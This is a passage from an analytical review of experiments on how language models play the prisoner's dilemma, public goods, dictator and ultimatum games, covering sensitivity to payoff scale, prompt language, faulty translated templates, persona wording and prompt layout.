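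This is a theorem about the game. It predicts that a player's behaviour will stay the same only if the player cares about nothing but the stated payoffs. These can include the partner's penalties, which scale by the same factor. A fixed motive outside the payoffs can make behaviour change with the scale. Suppose a player dislikes betraying its partner as much as it dislikes a penalty of 3. At scale 1, cooperating adds 2 to its own penalty if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects, so in a single round it cooperates only if it expects the partner to do so. At scale 0.1 the added penalties are 0.2 and 0.4, and it always cooperates. At scale 10 they are 20 and 40, and it always defects. Han and colleagues accept this limit on their prediction, since neither the interrogation story nor the persona scales with the payoffs.

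Rescaling also raises the stakes if the numbers stand for something real. A model that interpreted Han and colleagues' penalties as years in prison would face 2 years at one scale and 2,000 at another. A player who only wanted a shorter sentence would still do better with A in any single round, at every scale.

### Five models at ten scales

The experiment covers Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B-A22B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each playing against a copy of itself. Three of these are low-cost versions rather than their developers' most capable models. Han and colleagues used ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1000 and five prompt languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic). A line in the prompt described each copy as cooperative or selfish, which gives four pairings. Each game lasted ten rounds, a number stated in the prompt. They ran every combination ten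 times, for 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

The table gives cooperation rates averaged over languages and personas. The last column is the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest of the ten rates.

| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1000 | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
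| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Grok shows by far the largest effect. It mostly defects when the penalties are a few hundredths of a point and mostly cooperates when they are whole numbers, although the incentives are identical. It would rank among the least cooperative models if tested only at scale 0.01, and among the most cooperative if tested only at scale 2.

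Even if a model ignores the scale, the highest of its ten rates will exceed the lowest by chance, so Han and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times, which breaks any link between scale and behaviour, and recalculated the range between the highest and lowest rates each time. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the real one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reported p-value of 0.0025 means that four shuffles did.

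All five models therefore fail the invariance test, but some only slightly. Judging by the spread in Claude's results, chance alone would produce a range of very roughly five points, so a range of eight is a small departure from invariance. A sixth model, which Han and colleagues report separately because its provider had marked it as a preview, also fails, with a range of 7.2 points.

The change already appears in round 1, when a model has seen only the instructions and the penalties and cannot be reacting to its partner. Grok's cooperation rate in that round varied by 76 percentage points across the scales, Gemini's by 37 and GPT's by 31. Qwen was the exception, with a range of 5 points in round 1 and 10.5 afterwards. Round 1 has far fewer decisions than the other nine rounds combined, which inflates its range somewhat, but not enough to explain Grok's 76 points.

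The failure also occurs at larger numbers. Grok's cooperation rate falls from 87.7% at scale 10 to 65.4% at scale 100, then returns to 86.5% at scale 1000. The rate dips and recovers in all five languages, though the change is barely visible in Chinese. This pattern is hard to explain as a response to how much is at stake, because such a response would not be expected to reverse twice.

### What the average over models hides

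The cooperation rate averaged over the five models has a range of 15.4 points across scales, while the range for a single model is 24.9 points on average. The averaged rate varies less because the models move in different directions. Between scales 0.01 and 0.1, for instance, Gemini's cooperation rate falls by 9.8 points and GPT's rises by 10.2, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the average.

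Han and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves for all ten pairs of models and found a negative correlation in six. GPT's and Grok's curves have a correlation of 0.85, while Qwen's correlates negatively with both. Each correlation is based on ten points, and those involving Claude, whose curve is fairly flat, partly reflect noise. But the opposite trends in GPT and Qwen are clear from the rates themselves. More data would make the average curve more precise, but it wouldn't describe any of the models better.

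An effect of scale common to all the models accounts for 5.8% of the variation among the 250 combinations of model, language and scale, and differences between models in how they respond to scale account for 17.9%. Without Grok, the common effect shrinks to 0.9%, and chance could easily explain it. A study that reported only average cooperation across models at each scale could therefore conclude that payoff units hardly matter, even if each model was sensitive to them.

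An earlier experiment with three scales points to the same conclusion. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran the game with the penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

### Four possible explanations

Han and colleagues offer four explanations, more than one of which could be true.

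The fixed parts of the prompt may gain or lose influence as the numbers change. The interrogation story and the persona line are the same at every scale, so they may matter more when the penalties are tiny. In support of this, Han and colleagues found that the effect of the persona depends on the scale and even reverses in two models. However, the simplest version of this account, illustrated by the player with a fixed dislike of betrayal, predicts less cooperation as the scale rises. Gemini and Qwen do tend to cooperate less, but GPT and Grok cooperate more. A fixed motive for defecting would not explain this increase, because defection already has the lower penalty at every scale. The text would have to affect these two models in some less direct way. Removing the story or the persona while keeping the penalties would test this.

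The second explanation is that the change comes from how models process numbers. A model receives a number as one or more pieces of text, and 0.06 breaks into different pieces from 6. Payoffs below one are also rare in writing about rewards. This fits the finding that much of the change occurs at or below scale 1. Han and colleagues ran one simple test on Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two. Cooperation changed by about one percentage point, compared with 9.6 points when they raised the scale from 0.1 to 1. So extra zeros are not the cause in this model, but other features of the numbers could be. Grok's dip at scale 100 looks more like a reaction to particular numbers than to their size. Writing the penalties in words or in scientific notation would be a broader test.

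Post-training could also be responsible. Developers use different methods and data for it, and the models differ in how they follow instructions. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did for Llama-3-8B, would help isolate the effect of post-training.

Finally, the models may have learned from human writing that people behave differently when more is at stake. The human effects Han and colleagues review are modest. With higher stakes, contributions to public goods barely change, and people offer a slightly smaller share in dictator and ultimatum games. The effects are clearest when the money is large relative to the players' income. In the models, much of the change occurs between amounts that no person would find important, and its direction differs from model to model. If the models are copying people, they are doing it badly. A version of the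 game that only ranks the outcomes from best to worst would show how much of the models' behaviour depends on numerical payoffs.

Han and colleagues varied the scale but not the mechanisms through which it might act, so their design cannot separate these explanations, as they acknowledge.

In evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, the payoff scale can affect the outcome. If players in a finite population tend to copy those who earn more, larger payoffs make differences in earnings influence copying more strongly. In Han and colleagues' calculation with four simple strategies, the long-run share of players who always defect rises from 27% at scale 0.01 to almost 100% at scale 100. Across the five language models, the share of games that most resembled constant defection instead fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest. The calculation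 describes competition between strategies, not how a fixed language model responds to a prompt, so it doesn't directly predict the models' behavior, and it doesn't explain their results.

### FAIRGAME and the first comparisons between languages

The prompts for this experiment came from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), an existing software framework for running games between language models. Its prompt templates, in the same five languages, have gaps that the software fills with the penalties, the persona and the history of play. Buscemi and colleagues translated the English templates by machine and had native speakers edit the results.

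In February 2025, the study tested Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model, which appears as GPT-4 in the paper's list of models but as GPT-4o elsewhere. Each game had ten rounds, and the games covered every pairing of cooperative and selfish personas. The models knew the number of rounds in some games but not in others. The games produced 72,000 decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma came in three versions. The conventional one has the penalties that Han and colleagues later rescaled. The harsh version raises the penalty for mutual defection from 6 to 8 and for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, while the mild version raises only the penalty for mutual defection, also to 8. These changes alter how much two players gain by both cooperating instead of both defecting, so they are not rescalings. The gain is 4 in the conventional game, 3 in the harsh one and 6 in the mild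 one. On average, the models defected more in the harsh version and less in the mild one, as people do when the gains from cooperation shrink or grow.

The effect of language varied across models and games. Penalties in the prisoner's dilemma were generally lower in English, indicating more cooperation, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the OpenAI model when they were not told the number of rounds. Penalties stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral Large. Buscemi and colleagues also ran the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players prefer different outcomes but both get nothing unless they choose the same one. In all four models, French prompts led to more coordination than prompts in other languages.

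Buscemi and colleagues scored how inconsistent each model was between languages. They averaged each model's results over the rounds, took the variance across the five languages, and averaged that variance over the other conditions. They then divided every score by the highest one, so the scores rank the four models but do not show how many percentage points of cooperation separate one language from another. Mistral Large was the least consistent model, and Llama 3.1 405B was relatively steady.

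### Public goods in English and Vietnamese

Huynh and colleagues extended FAIRGAME to a public goods game with three players. In each of ten rounds, a player either contributes 10 or keeps it, and the multiplier for the common pot is 1.1, 2 or 2.9. A player who contributes 10 gets back 3.67 of it at the lowest multiplier and 9.67 at the highest. The player therefore always loses something by contributing, but only 0.33 at the highest multiplier.

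Cooperation increased with the multiplier in both languages. When the prompt described the players as selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o almost never contributed in either language. When it described them as cooperative, cooperation rates were higher in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. In Vietnamese, contributions also tended to fall more steeply in the early rounds.

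The gap was largest for GPT-4o, while Mistral Large contributed at virtually the same rate in both languages, so the paper's conclusion that English brought substantially higher cooperation "across all models" is too strong. The averages over time also come from only ten runs for Mistral Large, eight for Claude 3.5 Haiku and six for GPT-4o. Players react to one another over the ten rounds of a run, so a couple of early defections can lower the cooperation rate of the whole run. With so few runs, the 29-point figure is a rough estimate.

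### Letting the agents talk

If language affects how models cooperate, it may matter more when they exchange messages. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In half of the games, each player sent one message before every choice, and both could read the messages before choosing.

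In the prisoner's dilemma, messages lowered Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games, but raised them in Vietnamese. Llama's average penalties were still lowest in Vietnamese. For GPT-4o, messages generally raised the penalties slightly in all three languages.

Llama's pattern was roughly reversed in the Battle of the Sexes. Messages helped it coordinate in Vietnamese, or at least did no harm, but often made coordination slightly worse in English and Arabic. These results varied widely, and this game had only a third as many runs as the prisoner's dilemma. The effect of a message seems to depend on the model and the game at least as much as on the language, and the results do not support a general rule that communication strengthens or weakens the effect of a language.

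### Penalties with an instruction to maximise

Han and colleagues report that the models did not receive the same game in every language, although the comparisons between languages also assume that they did. In the Arabic and Chinese templates for the prisoner's dilemma, the four outcomes are penalties, but the stated goal is to maximise a reward. The templates in the other languages do not have this contradiction. Han and colleagues found it in the published FAIRGAME files and kept it so that their prompts would match the earlier protocol exactly.

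A model can resolve the contradiction by treating the numbers either as penalties to minimize or as rewards to maximize. Treating them as rewards produces a different game.

| How the model reads the numbers | Better choice, whatever the other does | Better outcome for both |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties to keep low | A (6 instead of 10, or 0 instead of 2) | Both choose B, for 2 each |
| Rewards to make high | B (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0) | Both choose A, for 6 each |

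The second reading is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with options A and B swapped. Han and colleagues count every choice of B as cooperation. A selfish model that misread the Arabic prompt would choose B and raise the recorded cooperation rate, while a model that misread it and tried to cooperate would choose A and lower the rate. Because the error could go in either direction, no simple correction will remove it.

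It is not known how often the models misread the prompt, but the mistake seems easy to make. Huynh and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes maximised its penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest payoff scale, although Han and colleagues report no contradiction in the Vietnamese template. Huynh and colleagues make a similar mistake in their own description of the game. They rank the four numbers as though higher were better, which would make A the cooperative option, and then call A defection.

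The data that Han and colleagues released could help show whether a model treats the numbers as rewards only in Arabic and Chinese. If it does, a persona that makes it choose B more often in English should make it choose A more often in those two languages.

### What is left of the language effect

The contradiction only slightly weakens the findings about payoff scale. The wording within each language was the same at all ten scales, so it cannot by itself cause the differences between scales. English, which doesn't have the contradiction, also has the largest range of any language in four of the five models. In Grok, the range in English is 85.5 points.

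The fault does much more damage to comparisons that involve Arabic or Chinese. Unless someone introduced it into the files after February 2025, the original FAIRGAME results for the prisoner's dilemma in those two languages have the same problem. The high penalties that Buscemi and colleagues found in Chinese could come from less cooperation, confusion about the goal, or both. The Arabic results in the communication study are also doubtful because that study used the same framework and translation method. The Battle of the Sexes states its payoffs as rewards, so an instruction to maximise them would be correct.

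Comparisons between English, French and Vietnamese are better supported. For each model and language, the table averages Han and colleagues' published cooperation rates over the ten scales. Each figure is based on 400 games.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese (faulty) | Arabic (faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
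| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |

Clear differences remain without the last two columns. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperates 23 points more in English than in Vietnamese, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 20 points more in French than in Vietnamese. With this many games, gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The fault therefore does not explain the whole effect, and the English and Vietnamese public goods results do not depend on the faulty templates at all.

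The remaining differences are harder to interpret. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a prompt's language brings out cultural norms that the model has learned from texts in that language. If so, a language should have broadly the same effect on different models, since much of their training text is the same. But compared with English, Vietnamese lowers cooperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, raises it in Grok and slightly in Gemini, and leaves it unchanged in Qwen. In Han and colleagues' analysis of all five languages, effects common to every model account for only 1.5% of the variation, while effects specific to a combination of model and language account for 17%. The faulty templates contribute to both figures, but the mixed results for Vietnamese do not depend on them.

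The cultural account is also too flexible. Huynh and colleagues use it to explain two opposite results, so neither result supports it. They sorted ten-round games by the strategy they most resembled. In the main text, they report that constant defection is most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and attribute this to cultural priors in the training data. In the appendix, which presents another analysis of strategies by language, they report that constant defection is most common in English and that Vietnamese prompts produce the most unconditional cooperation. They attribute this to individualistic writing in English and community-minded norms in Vietnamese.

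The differences between languages may simply come from the rewording that translation involves. Rewording a prompt in English can change cooperation by as much as any gap in the table. A French prompt may produce different results from an English one because it is in French, or because the translator chose a slightly stronger word for "penalty". Editing by native speakers is not enough to rule this out, since an instruction to maximise penalties got past the editors in two of the four languages. A convincing test would need bilingual readers to compare each sentence with the original, a few questions to check that the model can identify which outcome is better for it, and several paraphrases in every language. If results differ as much between two English versions of the game as between the English and Vietnamese versions, the gap between languages is not evidence that language itself affects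 cooperation.

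## Assigned personas

The prompts that Han and colleagues used also contain one line meant to change behaviour. In English it reads "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and each player sees only its own line. A persona instruction like this is the usual way to give a model a character. A company might tell a negotiating agent to be firm but fair, and a social scientist might fill a simulated town with agents of different temperaments. Both assume that the model's choices will match the description.

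That assumption can fail. A persona may have no effect, or the opposite of the effect its author intended. The effect may also depend on whether the description is laid out as bullet points or a paragraph. These failures should be judged differently. A cooperative and a selfish agent are supposed to behave differently, but if the selfish one cooperates more, something has gone wrong, either in the model or in what the prompt conveys about cooperation. Layout should make no difference, so changing only the layout is an invariance test.

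Phelps and Russell ran one of the first such experiments in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic, cooperative, competitive or self-interested characters and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The altruistic and selfish descriptions moved cooperation in the intended direction to some extent. However, the agents adapted poorly to their partners, and tended to cooperate more with defectors and less with cooperators. In some much newer models, descriptions are less reliable at moving cooperation in the intended direction.

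### Cooperative and selfish players

In the rescaling experiment, half of the players had a cooperative persona and half had a selfish one. The table shows the cooperation rate of the cooperative players minus that of the selfish players, in percentage points. A positive number means the personas worked as intended. The middle column covers the two smallest payoff scales, where no penalty in the prompt is greater than 1.

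| Model | Penalties of at most 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the preview model that Han and colleagues report separately, follows the persona at every scale, cooperating at least 55 points more as a cooperative player than as a selfish one. When the penalties are tiny, all the other models cooperate more as selfish players than as cooperative ones.

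The effect of the persona then reverses abruptly in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At scale 0.1, where the penalties are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, Claude cooperates in about 26% of its decisions as a cooperative player and 50% as a selfish one. At scale 0.25, where they are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the rates are 47% and 27%. Its average over the two personas only moves from 38% to 37%, so pooling the personas would have hidden the reversal. Gemini changes even more. At scale 0.1, it cooperates 98% of the time as a selfish player, 58 points more than as a cooperative one, but at scale 0.25 it cooperates 12 points more as a cooperative player.

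For GPT-5.4 Nano, the persona has little effect once the penalties exceed 1. The average gap of 2 points could be due to chance. An agent's developer could add "You are cooperative" to this model's prompt, see it cooperate often, and wrongly credit the instruction.

The persona has a large effect on Qwen, by contrast, but in the wrong direction. Over all ten scales, Qwen cooperated in 7% of its decisions when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish. In 60% of games, a Qwen player made the same choice in all ten rounds, compared with 9% for Claude. Qwen's cooperation rate was 75 percentage points higher after its own cooperation than after its own defection, while the partner's last move shifted it by only about 10 points. This suggests that the persona largely settles Qwen's play at the start, rather than making a small difference that grows as the players react to each other.

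### Did the models misread the task?

The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" could mean cooperative with the police. In the traditional prisoner's dilemma story, a suspect helps the police by giving evidence against the other suspect, which corresponds to Option A here. A model that interpreted the word this way would defect because it was described as cooperative. Han and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity the most likely reading of Qwen's and Grok's behaviour, but they did not test it and make no claim about the cause.

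This conjecture explains why Qwen chooses A as a cooperative player, but not why it usually chooses B as a selfish one. A is the dominant choice in any single round, so a selfish suspect also has a good reason to choose it. The conjecture would explain the choice of B only if the model also treated selfishness as refusing to help the police, even when refusing makes the suspect worse off.

Mistaking the penalties for rewards would explain both halves, because it makes B the selfish choice and A the cooperative one. A model that made this mistake and then followed its persona would appear to follow the opposite one. Han and colleagues checked that their records matched the game's payoffs, but note that this does not test whether the models understood the game. This explanation is therefore also a conjecture, though it requires fewer assumptions about what "selfish" means.

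Neither misreading alone explains why Claude and Gemini 3.5 switch direction between scales 0.1 and 0.25, because the story is the same at both scales. One possibility is that a model treats 6 as a punishment but 0.06 as some kind of score. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the same prompts and followed its persona throughout.

Small changes to the prompt could help distinguish between these explanations. If the model takes "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, replacing the line with "You are cooperative towards the other player" should make the persona shift its choices in the intended direction. If the model misreads the penalties, asking it which of two outcomes is better for it should reveal the mistake.

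### What the faulty templates can explain

The persona effects in the table are averages over five languages, including Arabic and Chinese, whose contradictory templates could confuse a model into acting out the opposite persona. Han and colleagues publish cooperation rates for each language, which limit how much of each reversal the faulty templates could have caused. For example, if a model cooperates in every decision in one language, its cooperative and selfish players behave identically there, so that language can't contribute to the reversal.

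Qwen's inversion is much too large to come from Arabic and Chinese alone. Even if selfish players always cooperated in those two languages and cooperative players never did, English, French and Vietnamese would still need an average reversal of about 85 points at the two smallest scales, and at least 45 points at the larger ones, to produce the published averages.

Grok's results are less clear. At scale 10, it cooperates in practically every decision in English, French and Vietnamese, so both personas must be cooperating in those languages. Its 21-point reversal at that scale therefore comes entirely from the Arabic and Chinese prompts, as does nearly all of its 23-point reversal at scale 1000. At scale 0.01, Grok cooperates rarely in Arabic and in well under half of its decisions in Chinese, so these two languages cannot account for the average reversal of 45 points. The other three must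 average at least 40 points. Grok does invert the persona at every scale in the pooled figures, as Han and colleagues report, but someone who used it in English with penalties of 20, 60 and 100 would find that the persona made no difference.

The same calculation confirms the reversal in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At scale 0.1, its selfish players must have cooperated about 65 points more than its cooperative ones, on average, in the three languages without the fault. The published rates don't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5's reversal at small penalties occurs in every language or comes entirely from Arabic and Chinese. Comparing the two personas within each language in the released transcripts would show which is true.

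### Personas that worked as intended

By contrast, players with selfish personas almost never contributed in the public goods games of Huynh and colleagues, while those with cooperative personas did. Equally short personas can therefore work well in another cooperation game. A shared pot leaves less doubt about whom the player is cooperating with, but these games involved different and older models, so the contrast does not prove that the interrogation story caused the reversals.

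Longer personas have also had the intended effect in some experiments. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies, including one of a primary school teacher who always keeps her word and one of a friendly car salesman who is always thinking of his own profit. They gave each biography to four small open models, Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, with a general prompt and no persona. In each of 15 rounds, both players sent a message in Portuguese and then chose Split or Steal at the same time. The payoffs were the traditional 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma with more vivid action labels.

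Both players chose Split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one player stole from a partner who split in fewer than 11%. Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to rate the biographies on five standard personality traits and sorted them into groups. Biographies built around trust and generosity, or around duty and discipline, produced the most consistent cooperation. Biographies built around suspicion or calculated self-interest produced more stealing, as intended, but mutual splitting was still their most common outcome.

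The group that cooperated least, which Leon and colleagues call analytical, contains only two characters, a rational and emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk and prefers high rewards to safety. Neither is suspicious or openly selfish, but stealing offers the highest reward, so their low cooperation makes some sense. Still, two biographies are too few to support a claim about analytical personalities, and the result could depend on a few words in either one.

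The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of personas. Each combination of biography, model and temperature setting played only one game, so each biography appears in eight games. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most games, whatever their biography, so most of the variation came from the two Gemma models. The experiment also did not control the partner's behaviour. Ministral often announced its decision at the end of its message, before GPT-4.1 mini had chosen, which could have made mutual splitting easier. The results fit the view that a biography can make a model more or less cooperative, but the choice of model appears to matter more.

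Leon and colleagues review other work with similar results for personality traits. Sakai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 personality profiles in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agreeableness led to more cooperation in all three models. Kagel and McGee (2014) found that agreeableness also strongly predicted cooperation in people. A description such as "trusting and eager to help others" may work better than the single word "cooperative" because it gives more detail about how the character treats other people. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compares the two kinds of description in the same game.

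### One character in three layouts

The experiments on format keep the persona the same and change how the prompt presents it. In their position paper, Ye and colleagues described a strategic player who aims to maximise its own payoff, writing the persona as a paragraph of prose, a descriptive bullet list and a table of keys and values. Two copies of a model given the same version then played the usual ten rounds, 30 times for each version. The later study by Ye and colleagues reports the same comparison with slightly different figures.

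| Model | Gap in cooperation, position paper | Largest gap, later study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points | 77.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point | 7.7 points |

The two papers' figures differ noticeably only for DeepSeek. The smaller figure may compare only two of the three layouts, while the larger is the widest gap among all three. DeepSeek is by far the steadiest of the four models on either figure.

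GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its decisions when its persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written in bullet points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With bullet points, players' average earnings also fell by 1.48 points per round, from nearly 3 to about 1.5, even though the persona's goal in both versions was to maximise earnings.

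The result is a failed invariance test only if the three texts mean the same thing. Ye and colleagues designed them to share one underlying meaning, and they do share the same goal. But turning a paragraph into a descriptive list or a table also changes its wording. A table needs a name for each entry, a list loses the words that connect sentences, and short entries can make a goal sound more like an order. The large gap is therefore very good evidence that the way an author writes a persona can decide how an agent behaves, but weaker evidence that layout alone can. A stricter test would keep every word in the same order and change only the line breaks and punctuation. It would also include several prose paraphrases to show how much rewording matters by itself.

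The distinction matters less to someone who writes personas. One version of this persona produced nearly full cooperation and the other produced frequent defection, yet a writer who converts a paragraph into bullet points to make it easier to read doesn't expect to change the character.

### Which version follows the instruction?

Ye and colleagues report that when a scripted partner always cooperated, GPT-5.2 scored 2.00 points per round more with the table version than with the prose version. A round with this partner gives 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so a difference of 2.00 is possible only if GPT-5.2 cooperated in practically every round with the prose and in practically none with the table. With the bullet version it scored 1.46 points less than with the table, which means that it cooperated about 73% of the time. These results seem to support the view that GPT-5.2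 may fail to act strategically with the prose version, because a player that maximises its score should defect against a partner who never retaliates.

When two copies played each other, however, the prose version earned about twice as much as the bullet version because its players kept cooperating. For a player maximising its own payoff, the best level of cooperation depends on how the partner will respond. A good strategic player would exploit an unconditional cooperator and cooperate with a partner who reciprocates. The prose version cooperated with reciprocating partners but failed to exploit unconditional cooperators. The main problem is that the layout changed which kind of partner the model played well against, even though it contained no information about the partner.

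The measured effect of format also depends on the partner. Ye and colleagues compared the prose and bullet versions against four scripted partners, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. For GPT-5.2, the average gap between the two versions was 27 points against these partners and 75 points when it played a copy of itself. The gap was also wider against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 46 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 29, but it was 9 points narrower for DeepSeek V3.2.

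Some of this widening is expected. When two copies of the model play each other using the same layout, changing the layout affects both players, and a defection by either can provoke the other. Three of the four scripted partners ignore what the model does. A developer who tested an agent's persona only against scripted partners could still underestimate its sensitivity to format by a factor of almost three.

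## Fairness choices in dictator and ultimatum games

The dictator and ultimatum games test a model's consistency across prompts more simply than the repeated prisoner's dilemma does, because they involve no long exchange with a partner.

### What each role reveals

A dictator's gift measures generosity most directly, because a proposer's offer may also reflect fear of rejection. A responder who rejects an offer gives up their own share to punish the proposer, which *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes as a costly way to enforce a fairness norm.

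Economists often describe all three choices with a formula that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. In this formula, a player values its own money, x, but dislikes any gap between x and the other player's money, y.

- If the other player has more, the outcome is worth x − α(y − x).
- If the player itself has more, the outcome is worth x − β(x − y).

The number α measures dislike of having less than the other player, and β measures dislike of having more. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

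Rejecting an offer gives the responder zero utility, so the responder should reject any offer with negative utility. These are offers below 27% of the money when α is 0.6, and below 33% when α is 1. A dictator who gives up one dollar narrows the gap by two, so giving raises the dictator's utility only if β is greater than one half. A player with typical values would therefore keep everything as a dictator but offer around 30% as a proposer. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates a model's β from its average ultimatum offer, which is a problem because a high offer may reflect the risk of rejection instead of a dislike of having more.

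### The same models in two roles

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, separated the two motives by having ten models play both dictator and ultimatum proposer. A model that takes the threat of rejection into account should offer more as a proposer than it gives as a dictator. They took their instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run with 916 people in northeast India, and changed them as little as possible for the dictator game. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times per condition.

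Only five models offered more when the other player could reject the offer: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (at every sum except the largest). The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more when the other player could not reject it. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish the two games. People usually offer more under the threat of rejection, although a person might feel more responsible for a powerless recipient. The prompt may have contributed, because the dictator version still called the deciding player a "proposer".

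DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, although it often offered more. It reasoned in writing about how little a responder might accept. Its larger offers are therefore poor evidence of generosity.

The wording of the instructions probably affected these results. Andersen and colleagues had chosen language meant to draw low offers from people. When Polachek and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to act like humans, offers rose in seven of the ten models. Most of those seven already offered more than people did, so the sentence tended to make them less like people. Mentioning that the player already had 493 rupees lowered offers in nine models, though only slightly in some. Prior earnings had no significant effect on people's offers.

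Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, varied the sum to be divided and whether the other player was a human or an AI. Some models came close to maximising their own payoff, others behaved much like people, and some offered more than half. Proposers gave up a larger share of the possible payoff when the responder was human. In a later version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that offers above half reflect the risk of rejection rather than altruism. If so, these models greatly overestimate that risk, since people rarely reject an equal split.

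### Equal splits under different wordings

For the dictator experiment in *Benevolent Dictators*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral wordings of an instruction to divide $10 with another participant. They ran each wording ten times, for up to 100 answers per setting. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message) one at a time, trying eight of each. Four of the system prompts were empty or very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other four were longer texts from a public collection of prompts for the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

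The study covered DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most of them typically split the money equally, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit, whereas people give about 28% on average. When the models did not split equally, they mostly gave away more than half, though Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others.

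The short system prompts made little difference except in Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's long prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Claude's prompt had little effect on any model. Einwiller and colleagues show these shifts only in plots, without averages, so readers cannot compare them precisely with the shifts in cooperation. They also contradict themselves by listing Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that barely changed, and by describing DeepSeek as close to an equal split in every setting despite its marked shift under its own prompt.

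The clearest failure of invariance was that Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both name the same currency. Gemini also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give a smaller share. Gemini and Grok, and to some extent Mixtral, responded erratically to small changes, while Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout. Some of the apparent noise could come from the scoring, because each model extracted the amounts from its own free-text answers.

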